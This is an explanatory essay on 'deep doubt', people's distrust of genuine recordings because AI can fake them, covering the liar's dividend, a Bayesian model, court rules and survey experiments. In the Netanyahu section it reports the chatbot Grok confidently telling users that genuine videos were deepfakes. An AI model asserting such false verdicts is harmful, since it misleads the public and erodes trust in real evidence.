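# Deep doubt: distrust of genuine photos, audio and video because AI can fake them

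## What deep doubt means and how it differs from the liar's dividend

Deep doubt is distrust of genuine photographs, audio and video because generative AI can make convincing fakes. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in existing material. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, of something that did not happen. The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit user who offered a free tool for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos, as the philosopher Regina Rini recounts in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020). Lawyers and philosophers soon extended it to realistic digital forgery in general.

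Most deepfakes come from two kinds of software, which Casu, Guarnera and colleagues (2023) describe in *GenAI Mirage*. In a generative adversarial network, one program makes samples while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and training ends when the second can no longer tell the difference. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into something like its training material, step by step. The results can now confuse even people who know they are watching AI-made video. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes a commenter on Sora, OpenAI's platform for such video: "Genuinely forgot I was watching Sora and thought this was real."

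### Where the two terms come from

The journalist Benj Edwards coined "deep doubt" in an article for the technology site Ars Technica on 18 September 2024. Wired republished the article, according to *AI, Lies, and Deep Doubt*, a TechFrontiers blog post (2024) that defines the term as public scepticism of authentic media due to AI's capabilities. The Hustle's *What's the 'deep doubt' era?* defines it more loosely as a time when people question everything they see online. The looser definition also covers people who rightly question fakes, but deep doubt is a problem only when people doubt real recordings.

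Edwards argued that because of this scepticism, people can now more credibly deny that real events happened. The Hustle reports his advice to listen to credible sources and look for context that corroborates a recording, such as other images or other angles of the same event. But the same article notes that trust has eroded in the media and in governments, which people would normally consult to settle such questions.

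Edwards was building on an earlier idea, the "liar's dividend", a phrase from the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. They posted their article *Deep Fakes* online in July 2018, and the *California Law Review* published a version in 2019. Most of the harms they survey come from people believing a fake. They list the liar's dividend last and call it different in kind, because the liar is denying something true.

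Chesney and Citron describe two ways deepfakes help someone deny the truth. An accused person can fabricate a recording that contradicts the accusation, which they consider risky unless the other side lacks the skill to expose it. The person can also claim that a genuine recording is fake, and the liar's dividend is whatever advantage this false denial brings. The denial takes almost no effort, but it works only if the audience already knows that convincing fakes exist.

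That last condition produces the article's best-known paradox. Chesney and Citron write that "this dividend flows, perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public". Campaigns that warn people about deepfakes are meant to protect them from fabricated evidence, but a liar can use the same warning to cast doubt on authentic evidence. Chesney and Citron expected the effect to accompany existing distrust of the news, the habit of answering damaging reports with "fake news", and people's tendency to accept whatever excuse suits their beliefs. They thought authoritarian leaders would gain most, reasoning that when people stop agreeing on facts, power goes to whoever has the most prominent opinion.

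All of this was a forecast, and the passage on the dividend gives only a hypothetical case. The paradox also rests on an unstated assumption that education makes people more suspicious without making them much better at telling real from fake. Researchers call that ability discernment, and it differs from a general readiness to call things fake. A course that raised discernment enough would leave liars worse off. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the pessimistic assumption in *Echoes of Doubt*, where they found that exposure to information about generative AI made news less believable.

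### An attitude and a payoff

Deep doubt and the liar's dividend are different, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. Deep doubt is an attitude among audiences, while the liar's dividend is the benefit a particular person gets from denying that real evidence is genuine. Deep doubt makes that benefit easier to get, but each can occur without the other.

An early case of doubt that didn't depend on a false denial comes from Gabon. In late 2018 the country's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke that had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents said the video was machine-generated, and some thought he was dead and the military was using his image to hold on to power. Bongo later reappeared, so the video was probably real, but Rini reports that the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt. The example is imperfect because his opponents stood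 to gain from the doubt, but at least some of them seem to have believed what they were saying, and Bongo had good reason to want people to trust the video. Viewers have also dismissed genuine videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, without any false denial from his side.

A politician can also benefit from a false denial even if the public's general trust doesn't change. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) summarises survey experiments in which false denials raised support for politicians without lowering trust in the media.

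Dismissing a recording as a deepfake can also fail. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudanese social media, includes a tweet by a man named Ardol, who said that opponents had used AI and publicly available voice samples to fabricate footage. Only 1.9% of the responses accepted this. Most commenters thought the recording had too many insider jokes and too much local jargon for AI to have produced it. The liar's dividend therefore depends on the audience finding forgery plausible in the particular case.

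Two similar terms have come up in forensic science and in law. The first is "impostor bias", which Casu and colleagues define as distrust of images, audio and video that a person holds before examining them, because AI could have made them. This is nearly the same as deep doubt, but it focuses on forensic examiners and judges and adds the claim that the distrust is a systematic error. They call it "a hypothetical bias with no empirical basis yet". Their description is also inconsistent about whether the biased person doubts authentic media or AI-made media that looks authentic. Doubting the latter would not be an error.

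*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) uses a narrower term, "synthetic doubt", for a challenge to digital evidence in a legal proceeding on the ground that AI may have made or altered it. For example, a military commander faced with a video of himself giving an unlawful order might say that someone cloned his voice. The term refers to the challenge itself, whether or not the person making it is sincere or the judges share the doubt.

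### Doubt as an inference

Some deep doubt may be irrational, but even a viewer who reasons flawlessly will come to doubt genuine recordings if she thinks fakes are common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) expresses this using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

Suppose a recording has gone through an AI detector, which is software that estimates whether AI made a file, and the detector has not flagged it. Let π be the share of recordings that are fake, s the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags. Then the probability that the unflagged recording is genuine is

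(1 − π)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)].

The top line counts genuine recordings that pass the detector, and the bottom line counts everything that passes. (The full version has a further term for genuine recordings that carry a signed record of their origin, here set to zero.)

An invented example shows how this works. The detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. Take 1,000 recordings and vary what viewers believe about them:

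| What viewers believe | Genuine and unflagged | Fake and unflagged | Chance that an unflagged recording is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% are fake | 855 | 20 | 98% |
| 50% are fake | 475 | 100 | 83% |
| 50% are fake, and the detector catches 95% of fakes | 475 | 25 | 95% |

The reasonable level of doubt about a genuine, unflagged recording rises from about 2% in the first row to about 17% in the second, only because viewers think fakes are more common. The camera, the file and the event are the same in both rows.

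The third row bears on Chesney and Citron's paradox, because the "detector" in the formula could also be a viewer's own trained eye. A media literacy course might raise the share of fakes people catch from 80% to 95%, but also leave them thinking that half of all recordings are fake. Its graduates would then trust a genuine recording slightly less than they did before. To get back to the original 98%, they would have to catch nearly 98% of fakes. The paradox can therefore hold even when the training works, if people's estimate of how common fakes are rises enough to outweigh their improved skill.

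Darapaneni and colleagues define the liar's dividend as one minus the probability in the formula. This seems to merge two things that the previous section separated, the viewer's doubt and the denier's benefit from it. The formula gives the viewer's doubt, but the benefit depends on the setting. A 17% chance of forgery might matter in a criminal court, which needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, but make no difference to a voter who has already decided.

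The paper makes a second slip by defining π as the actual share of fakes in circulation, although by its own explanation denials gain credibility from how common people *believe* fakes to be. Deep doubt depends on that belief. If the true share is 10% and viewers think it is 50%, they will doubt genuine recordings far more than the facts warrant. The gap between 2% and 17% is then unjustified doubt, and correcting the belief would shrink it even if the number of fakes stayed the same.

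Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats the share of fakes as given, when campaigns and platforms in fact influence it. They also concede that it assumes people update their beliefs in this orderly way, which research on fake news suggests they mostly don't. If so, they argue, the damage is less that voters believe fakes than that they feel entitled to disbelieve what is real. The model also applies one base rate to every recording, whereas viewers ask who would bother to forge this one. A commenter in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* dismissed a claim of voice-faking on that ground, telling the speaker that he was too unimportant to be worth the effort. The model also has no term for a denial, which presumably works, when it does, by getting viewers to think one particular clip is more likely to be forged.

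### Did recordings ever have a special standing?

How much any of this matters depends on what recordings did for people before deepfakes, and philosophers disagree about that.

Don Fallis of Northeastern University writes in *Seeing is not believing* that people need sources they can trust without much verification. Seeing something directly is one such source, and for distant events video is often the next best. This was partly because faking video took time and money, as Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains in its account of his view. Once fakes are quick and cheap to make, a video carries less information about whether the event happened. If a clip of a minister taking a bribe would almost never exist unless the minister had taken one, seeing it should make a viewer nearly certain of the bribe. It should raise her confidence much less if such clips turn up whether or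 not the minister is guilty. This is the same effect as in the formula above, and it doesn't depend on anyone being fooled.

Rini makes the stronger claim that recordings are an "epistemic backstop" that keeps ordinary testimony honest. Sometimes they correct testimony after the fact. President Nixon denied any part in the Watergate cover-up until he had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation, and he resigned within weeks. More often, she thinks, recordings keep people honest without being played. People who speak about public events know that a camera may have been running, so they have a reason to be truthful and careful even if they aren't naturally honest.

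A backstop has to be independent of what it supports. Rini holds that recordings qualify because watching one is close to perceiving the event, whereas a painting is only as reliable as the painter. She fears that deepfakes will make recordings no more authoritative than paintings, through a series of "backstop crises", public fights over whether some explosive tape is real. She imagines a 2020 recording of Donald Trump colluding with Russian agents, followed by a denial from Trump. Opinion would split along party lines, and Rini, who says she is no fan of Trump, admits that she would have serious doubts about the tape herself. Whoever won the argument, everyone would have learned that an authoritative recording can be challenged, and would wonder about the next one. She considers this reflexive distrust of all recordings more dangerous than belief in fakes.

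Rini argues that AI fakes could damage trust in recordings even though decades of Photoshop haven't destroyed trust in photographs. Among other things, Rini says that video grips people more than still images do, and that machine learning lets a forger answer a challenge by generating a second, corroborating recording. Producing such a recording used to make a witness much more credible.

Joshua Habgood-Coote, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), thinks Rini misdescribes how people trusted recordings before deepfakes. In his view, trusting a recording was more like trusting a thermometer than simply seeing. A thermometer's user depends, usually without noticing, on the people who design, calibrate and maintain it. Viewers of recordings likewise depend on practices of filming, editing and publishing, and on norms that punish those who cheat. Deepfakes break those norms and lower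 the standing of video. But misleading edits, false captions and altered playback speeds were already breaking them, so the change is one of degree.

Much of Habgood-Coote's case is historical. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert sold composite photographs of atrocities by the Paris Commune, made by putting Communards' heads on actors' bodies. Retouching was routine in early newspaper photography. He credits professional discipline more than technology with changing this. Press photographers publicly committed themselves to accuracy and began to use "faker" as an insult, and in time readers had reason to trust them.

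Some of Habgood-Coote's supporting evidence is now out of date. He points to the crude fake videos of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin that circulated in 2022, and stresses how much skill and computing power a good deepfake takes, citing a journalist who in 2019 spent two weeks and $552 on one. By May 2025 Edwards was putting the price of a realistic video at $1.50, in a passage that Hoizey (2025) quotes in *AI video just took a startling leap in realism. Are we doomed?*. The argument about norms still holds, because it doesn't depend on deepfakes being crude. But the historical parallel is weaker than it was. Press photographers were a fairly small profession that could police itself, and it is hard to see who would police everyone with a phone. Habgood-Coote does expect deepfakes to do harm, with the worst of it falling on women and racial minorities, through pornography and propaganda.

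In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) also reply to Fallis within his own framework, comparing recordings to signals between animals. They grant that deepfakes may produce more false positives, but argue that the resulting threat to knowledge could still be negligible.

If Fallis is right, trust in video should decline roughly as convincing fakes become cheaper and more common, and it should recover if something makes genuine footage hard to imitate again. Rini's view implies that each public controversy should leave people more suspicious even of unrelated recordings, including footage from reputable sources, and that public figures should grow more careless about the truth as recordings lose their power to embarrass them. She thought in 2020 that this might take only a few years.

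Habgood-Coote would expect trust to depend on the source, with anonymous clips losing credibility and footage from outlets with a record of honesty keeping most of theirs. Edwards has moved close to this position, writing in the 2025 passage that "the credibility of the source becomes our primary anchor to truth". Hoizey agrees, but doubts that people bother to assess a source that flatters them. Habgood-Coote told Marketplace in *Should we worry about deepfakes and an epistemic apocalypse* (2023) that nobody becomes sceptical of all video after seeing one deepfake, though they might after reading a book that says the apocalypse is here.

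## Real recordings dismissed as AI

People call real recordings fake for different reasons. A politician may seek a "liar's dividend" by dismissing a recording to escape the consequences of what it shows. Strangers may doubt a video without seeking any such benefit, even when its subject badly wants them to believe it.

### Denials by people with a stake

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed on his social network, Truth Social, that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake the crowd at her rally at a Detroit airport. Thousands of people had been there, and reporters and supporters had filmed them from many angles. Trump used the tactic slightly differently from the way Chesney and Citron described, to attack evidence of an opponent's popularity rather than to deny something he had done himself.

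On 1 September 2025 an Instagram account posted footage of someone stepping onto a second-floor windowsill of the White House and tossing down what looked like a black plastic bag. A White House official explained that it showed a contractor doing "regular maintenance" while the president was away, Bennett (2025) reports in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* Hours later Trump told reporters that the video was "probably AI-generated", because the building's windows are armoured and do not open. According to Smith (2025), in *Trump says the video of garbage bags dropped*, he added, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI."

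The evidence that the video is real consists of statements by several officials. Theincident is a weak example of the liar's dividend, since the footage showed nothing obviously damaging and Trump may have believed what he said about the windows. His staff had also undercut the denial before he made it. His remark about blaming AI is more revealing because it shows that he understood the tactic well enough to joke about it or recommend it, though it is hard to tell which he was doing.

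Mubarak Ardol, the Sudanese politician whose tweet came up earlier, had much more to lose. In June 2023 someone leaked a recording of him talking with other political figures, including Nour Al-Daem Taha, about the 2018 revolution and its leaders. In July Ardol published what he called a joint statement with Taha, which blamed AI for the recording. "It is now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even those who are deceased," he wrote, alluding to a rumour that a Sudanese commander had died. Public investigations found the recording authentic, according to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*.

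Of 105 well-liked comments on the tweet, 91.4% expressed distrust of the denial. Among the reasons the study coded for this distrust, the most common was disbelief that AI could have made the recording (35.2%). Calls for Ardol to stand by his words made up 23.4%, and his reputation 16.4%. One commenter pointed to a moment where two voices overlapped in a way that AI could not then imitate. However, these were the most-liked replies on X, and people who accepted the excuse had little reason to post.

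The same study looked at comments on an AI-generated recording in which the head of Sudan's army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order an attack on civilians. 82.1% of commenters distrusted the tweet and 9.4% trusted it, so the fake recording convinced more of them than Ardol's false denial did. But only 10.3% of the sceptics' coded reasons mentioned AI or fabrication, while 37% concerned the person who posted the tweet. Some accepted the recording as real and defended what the general said in it. The sceptics were often right by luck, and the same habits could lead them to reject a real recording of a general they liked.

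During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, a vice-presidential candidate said that a video of a campaign speech he had made in public was fake. Journalists took it to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which the human rights organisation WITNESS set up in March 2023 to connect fact-checkers and reporters with forensic experts. The experts confirmed that the video was authentic, but *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that they struggled to provide evidence for that conclusion. Experts who think a video is real can only report that they found no flaws, which persuades people less than pointing to a flaw in a fake.

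### Netanyahu's fingers

In March 2026 many people said they didn't believe Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu's videos. Unlike Ardol, he wanted people to believe them.

On 12 March, in the second week of a war between Iran and the US and Israel, Netanyahu gave a televised press conference. People online shared a low-resolution freeze-frame in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers, a well-known flaw of older image generators. They concluded that the video was AI-generated and that Netanyahu was dead. The next day, *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference* (Tuquero, 2026) compared the frame with the rest of the footage and found five fingers on each hand throughout. A trick of the light had probably made part of his palm look like a finger. Netanyahu had also answered reporters' questions by video link, and several outlets had covered the event.

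By then Grok, the chatbot built into X, had told users that the hand "clearly shows six fingers" and called this a classic AI artefact. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, describes a feedback loop in which people doubted a video, software output supported the doubt, and they cited that output as proof.

Netanyahu posted a video on 15 March from a café near Jerusalem, holding up both hands for the camera. Viewers objected that his coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Grok called this video a deepfake too. Sceptics also shared an AI detector's score of "96.9 percent AI-generated", though other detectors reached the opposite conclusion (Chopra, 2026, *What's real anymore?*). On 16 March he posted footage of himself greeting people outdoors, and viewers noticed a ring that seemed to vanish from his finger. X users attached a warning that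 the footage was fake through Community Notes, the platform's system for adding corrections to posts. The next day he appeared with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, and confirmed that he was alive, but some viewers then said his ears were the wrong shape.

There is strong evidence that the café video is real, and most of it does not come from AI detectors. The café published its own pictures of the visit. Its interior matched a video its designers had posted the previous September, and the screen turned out to show a date in 2026, according to Tuquero (2026). GetReal Security, a deepfake-detection company, found no signs of AI, though two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results. Three expert teams from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force judged the video very likely authentic. Some of their tools flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the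 contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket.

Detection software can mistake an editing effect or a sharp edge for a trace of forgery, and it takes someone who understands images to rule out that mistake. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a case in Georgia where blurred sections and a red circle marking a key area led a detection tool to flag a video that prosecutors were using against protesters. Free online detectors have also wrongly flagged a genuine video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar. A member of the public who checks a video with one of these tools and gets a score of 97% has been careful, but can still be misled.

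Partisans helped start the Netanyahu rumour. Tuquero traces it to claims on 9 March that an Iranian strike had killed Netanyahu's brother. These seem to have come from Tasnim, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which cited an interview on the Russian-backed channel RT. An X account called "The Kremlin" later posted a fabricated message in which the prime minister's office appeared to say it was trying to reach him. People also took ordinary events as evidence for the rumour. Netanyahu missed a meeting, two US envoys cancelled a trip, and the US treasury secretary left a television interview to see the president. One post about that interview said Netanyahu was dead and got 8.3 million views. X pays some users according to the attention they attract, so a person could spread the rumour for money without caring about the war.

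It is less clear how many people believed any of this. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but that count includes jokes and presumably posts denying it. Chowdhury writes that the internet "had already made up its mind", and that none of the videos was enough. This goes beyond the evidence, since nobody seems to have polled the people who watched them. A few thousand determined sceptics could have produced most of what he describes, even if most viewers accepted the café video as real.

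### A commander rumoured dead

Early in Sudan's civil war, which began in April 2023, supporters of the army claimed that Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, the enemy commander known as Hmedti, had died. When he appeared in new videos, they said that AI had made them. Others suggested a twin, a double or a humanoid robot. Detection software did not support the claim about AI, but well-known politicians repeated that he was dead. Ardol drew on this rumour to make his own excuse more plausible when he spoke of imitating the voices of the deceased.

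The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed people about the episode. Of 378 who had seen a video of Hmedti after hearing false reports of his death, 52.6% believed it was real. The other 47.4% either distrusted it or weren't sure. The published figure doesn't separate these two groups, or distinguish doubters who suspected AI from those who suspected a twin. If half of the 47.4% disbelieved the video, about one in four of the 378 viewers rejected genuine footage.

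Partisans had a clearer role in this rumour than in the one about Netanyahu. But *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* also attributes its success to an audience that wanted it to be true, because Hmedti's death would have punished him for what he had done to them or might have ended the war. In the same survey, 33.1% of 557 people said the news had made them happy. That could explain why this claim did so much better than Ardol's, which needed a hostile public to let him off. The gap between 47.4% and 1.9% means little by itself, since one figure comes from a survey that counted the unsure and the other from comments. On this account, AI gave people an excuse to believe what they already wanted to, which fits the rival theory of the robot.

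### When suspicion is reasonable

Some claims that a recording is fake are true, and fakes often circulate alongside real footage of the same events. While people were wrongly dismissing Netanyahu's press conference as fake, an AI-made video of a man resembling him lying on a heap of rubble was circulating. During the same war, Trump wrote that footage of burning buildings and ships was "FAKE NEWS, generated by AI". Some such footage was AI-generated, including a video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing that had more than 12 million views. A blanket denial like Trump's is hard to refute because it covers both fake and real clips.

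Even people reporting a real atrocity may use a fake image. After a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, an official Iranian account posted an image of a child's bloodied backpack. The news agency AFP found that it was very likely AI-generated. Children had died in the strike, but anyone who wanted to deny it could now cite the fake image as evidence.

Official sources have also given people reasons to doubt them. In January 2026 the White House shared an altered picture of an arrested protester in Minneapolis, with tears added and her skin darkened, according to Poynter (2026). When Trump posted a photograph of the captured Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in handcuffs, journalists hesitated to use it, partly because he had posted manipulated images before. Habgood-Coote would expect this kind of source-based trust. But some doubt in the same weeks seems to have had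 less to do with the source. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a genuine video surfaced of an earlier encounter between him and federal officers, and many people replied that it was AI.

### In court

People on social media can call a video fake without giving a reason, but a court can demand one. Tesla's lawyers had no evidence of fakery when they suggested in 2023 that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, and the judge rejected their argument.

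The plaintiffs in a wrongful-death case wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recordings in which he praised the safety of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla replied in a filing, quoted in Interaksyon's *Elon, or deepfake?*, that Musk couldn't remember the details and that he, "like many public figures, is the subject of many 'deepfake' videos". The company didn't say that any particular clip was fake, but it declined to rule that out, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety could* (2023).

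Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's argument "deeply troubling". In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, she wrote that it would let famous people say anything in public and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake". She tentatively ordered Musk to sit for up to three hours of questions, including whether he had made the statements. This was a simple solution, because a false denial under oath would risk perjury. It wouldn't work for a recording of someone who is dead, unidentified or beyond the court's reach, or of a criminal defendant with a right to stay silent.

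US federal courts could already stop lawyers from spreading general doubt, too. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) cites two examples. In 2019 an appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because the defendant hadn't connected it to the messages in his case. In 2021 a court threw out a judgment for the defence after its lawyer told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

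Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts evidence rules for the federal courts. Under the present Rule 901, a party who offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is what the party says it is. The committee has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), for claims that generative AI fabricated an item, and it works in two steps:

1. The party calling the item fake must produce evidence from which a reasonable person could find that it is. Simply asserting "deepfake" isn't enough.
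2. If that party succeeds, the side offering the item must show that it is more likely than not authentic. A witness who says the recording looks right will not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake could fool the witness too.

The first step would have defeated Tesla's argument. The second would make life harder for people with genuine recordings, but only once someone had produced real grounds for suspicion. I worry most about a poor defendant who suspects a forgery but can't afford an expert to back this up, since the draft requires evidence before the court will look into it.

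The draft is on hold for now because the committee decided in May 2026 that courts had seen too few deepfake disputes to justify a change, noting that only fifteen judges in a Federal Judicial Center survey reported having dealt with one. It wanted the text ready in case such disputes become more common. It also postponed a separate proposal, Rule 707, on the reliability of evidence that everyone agrees AI produced. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether either rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. That month OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could challenge the courts, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports. Even so, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project on AI evidence, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges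 Protest*.

Showing that a recording is genuine is harder at the International Criminal Court. Its recordings often come from phones in war zones and pass through messaging apps that remove the data showing when and where they were made. The missing data then looks like a sign of tampering, even though the cause is innocent. The court's founding treaty also forbids shifting the burden of proof onto the accused, so judges can't require a defendant to prove that a video is fake.

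*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* proposes a lower threshold for objections than the American draft. The side offering a video would first give a basic account of where it came from. The objector would then have to give a concrete reason for doubting that item, but wouldn't have to prove anything. If the reason was good enough, the judges would examine the item's reliability, more closely when more was at stake. The paper tests this on hypothetical scenarios because the court's judges haven't yet ruled on a deepfake objection.

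It also points out that an objection the judges eventually reject may still delay a trial, force the other side to pay for experts and give a defendant's supporters a claim to repeat outside the courtroom. A defendant can therefore benefit from the liar's dividend even if nobody in court believes the lie.

### How common is it?

These cases prove that people falsely call real recordings fake and that audiences sometimes doubt genuine ones unprompted. They can't show how often either happens, because journalists and researchers picked them for being striking. They probably also make denial look less effective than it is, because they include only recordings that someone has shown to be genuine. If a false denial succeeds, people still believe the recording is fake or at least consider it disputed, so it doesn't appear here.

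The closest figure to a rate comes from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) reports that about one-third of the cases people send to the Force involve authentic media that someone has wrongly called AI. It attributes the mistakes to "political actors or confused audiences", so the figure includes both lies and honest doubt. Two months earlier, WITNESS's director, Sam Gregory, had described the same third as people "flat out denying that an event occurred", in an interview in WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026). He was discussing the floods in Valencia, where people had claimed that real events were AI fabrications. His wording leaves out honest doubt and makes the figure sound like a measure of the liar's dividend alone.

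The one-third is a share of hard, disputed cases, so it doesn't mean that people reject a third of real footage. Journalists send the Force only what they can't settle themselves, which leaves out the real videos that everyone accepts. WITNESS also doesn't say how many cases the one-third is based on. Its 2025 report on detection tools drew on more than 40 cases, according to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, and 36% of the cases that the Force had analysed gave no reliable result. If the Force had handled only about 40 cases, a third would be about thirteen recordings, but the total is presumably larger by now.

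Claims about the trend have even less evidence to support them. Wojciak and anlen, who both work at WITNESS, wrote in December 2025 that people were mislabelling authentic content as AI at a rate "rising even faster" than AI manipulation. They may well be right, since they see the cases, but they give no numbers.

Fact-checkers don't agree on how common the fakes are. Gregory said in March 2026 that AI-made content was potentially a majority of what fact-checkers were handling from the conflicts in the Middle East. AFP said it had debunked more than 500 false claims since the war with Iran began, and that between a fifth and a quarter of them used AI. The two may be counting different things. But if professionals can differ by a factor of two or more about the same war, an ordinary viewer has little hope of guessing how suspicious to be.

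## What experiments and surveys show

Experiments can show whether a false denial helps the person who makes it. Researchers present the same scandal to randomly chosen groups and change only what the politician says about it. Real cases can't answer this question because nobody knows how the public would have reacted to silence. Other experiments test deep doubt more closely by measuring how readily people reject genuine recordings when nobody has denied anything.

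### Does a false denial pay?

The largest test is a series of five survey experiments by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2025. They surveyed 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, making an offensive or embarrassing remark. The remarks were real, but the researchers invented the politicians' responses. They chose politicians who no longer held or sought office, so that the study wouldn't affect an election.

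In most of the experiments, some participants saw no response, while others read a claim that the story was fake. One version of the claim suggested that with so much misinformation around, nobody can be sure what is true. The other blamed the politician's opponents and the media, giving supporters a reason to back the politician.

Stressing uncertainty and blaming opponents both worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and political psychologists would call 0.2 a medium effect.) In the first experiment, the share of people who said they wouldn't support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. De Kleer notes in *Cry “Fake News” and Gain Support* (2024) that independents and even supporters of the other party moved in the politician's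 favour.

Video was much harder to deny. Two of the experiments showed some participants the footage itself, and only one of the four resulting tests found that denial raised support. In November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, although the same tactic had failed in February 2021. Greater awareness of deepfakes might explain the difference, since the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. But the later experiment also came just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties were on people's minds, and one positive result in four could be due to chance. The comparison with text is also imperfect, because politicians in the text version only had to deny a story, whereas those in the video version had to claim that somebody had gone to the trouble of making a deepfake.

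It is less clear that these gains come from the audience's awareness of fakes, as Chesney and Citron's theory requires. One of the experiments compared the uncertainty claim with a plain denial and with an apology. The claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be chance. Politicians could deny things long before deepfakes, so if "that's fake news" works no better than "I never said it", the new excuse adds little. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno raise the possibility that plain denials also work better now than they used to, but they can't test this with their data.

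The evidence on belief is also mixed. Three experiments found that the false claims had no clear effect on whether people believed the scandal, even though the claims raised support for the politician. The last experiment asked more specifically whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. The earlier questions may have been too vague to detect this effect. Some voters may also like a politician who fights back, whether or not they believe the excuse.

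Trust in the media didn't fall when politicians claimed fakery instead of staying silent, but it had little room to fall. Only 23% to 33% of the participants who saw no response said they trusted the media. Fact-checking may help counter such claims. In one experiment, a statement rejecting the politician's claim eliminated the support the politician gained by making it. The gain in that comparison was only 0.08 standard deviations and barely significant, so this is weak evidence that fact-checks could undo a larger gain.

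A later experiment found a large effect with video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, analysed answers from 182 people, mostly students, recruited through German-language social media and a survey-exchange site in early 2024. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech, and imagined finding it online with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

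On a seven-point scale, the politicians' leadership ratings averaged about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. People who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video. Like the American experiments, this one found no effect on trust in the media.

The two sets of results don't necessarily contradict each other, because they use different comparisons. The American video tests compared a false denial with silence, while the German one compared it with an apology. Apologising for being drunk at work confirms that the politician was drunk, which could by itself lower leadership ratings. The German test had no group that saw no response, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the lie raising ratings and how much from the apology lowering them.

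Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's results are some evidence against this explanation, because a false claim did better than an apology by only a tenth of a standard deviation in their experiment. The gap in the German experiment was about ten times as large. But the politicians in Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's experiment were apologising for offensive remarks, where an apology can repair some of the damage. The German experiment involved drunkenness, which bears directly on whether someone is fit to lead, and it measured leadership.

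Grohmann and colleagues defend comparing an apology with falsely calling the video fake by arguing that an apology was the customary response before deepfakes, when denying what a video showed wasn't feasible. The result matters because a politician choosing between the two would want to know that lying leaves them better off. But it doesn't show that the lie convinced people. Only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap in leadership ratings came through participants' belief that the video was manipulated. Even that portion rests on a correlation, and participants who already thought the politician capable may have been more willing to accept the excuse.

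Familiarity could also explain some of the difference. Respondents found half of the videos in the American studies somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe things they have come across before. The German participants didn't know the clips or the politicians. They also had no vote or party at stake, unlike the Sudanese commenters in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, whose distrust mostly followed their politics.

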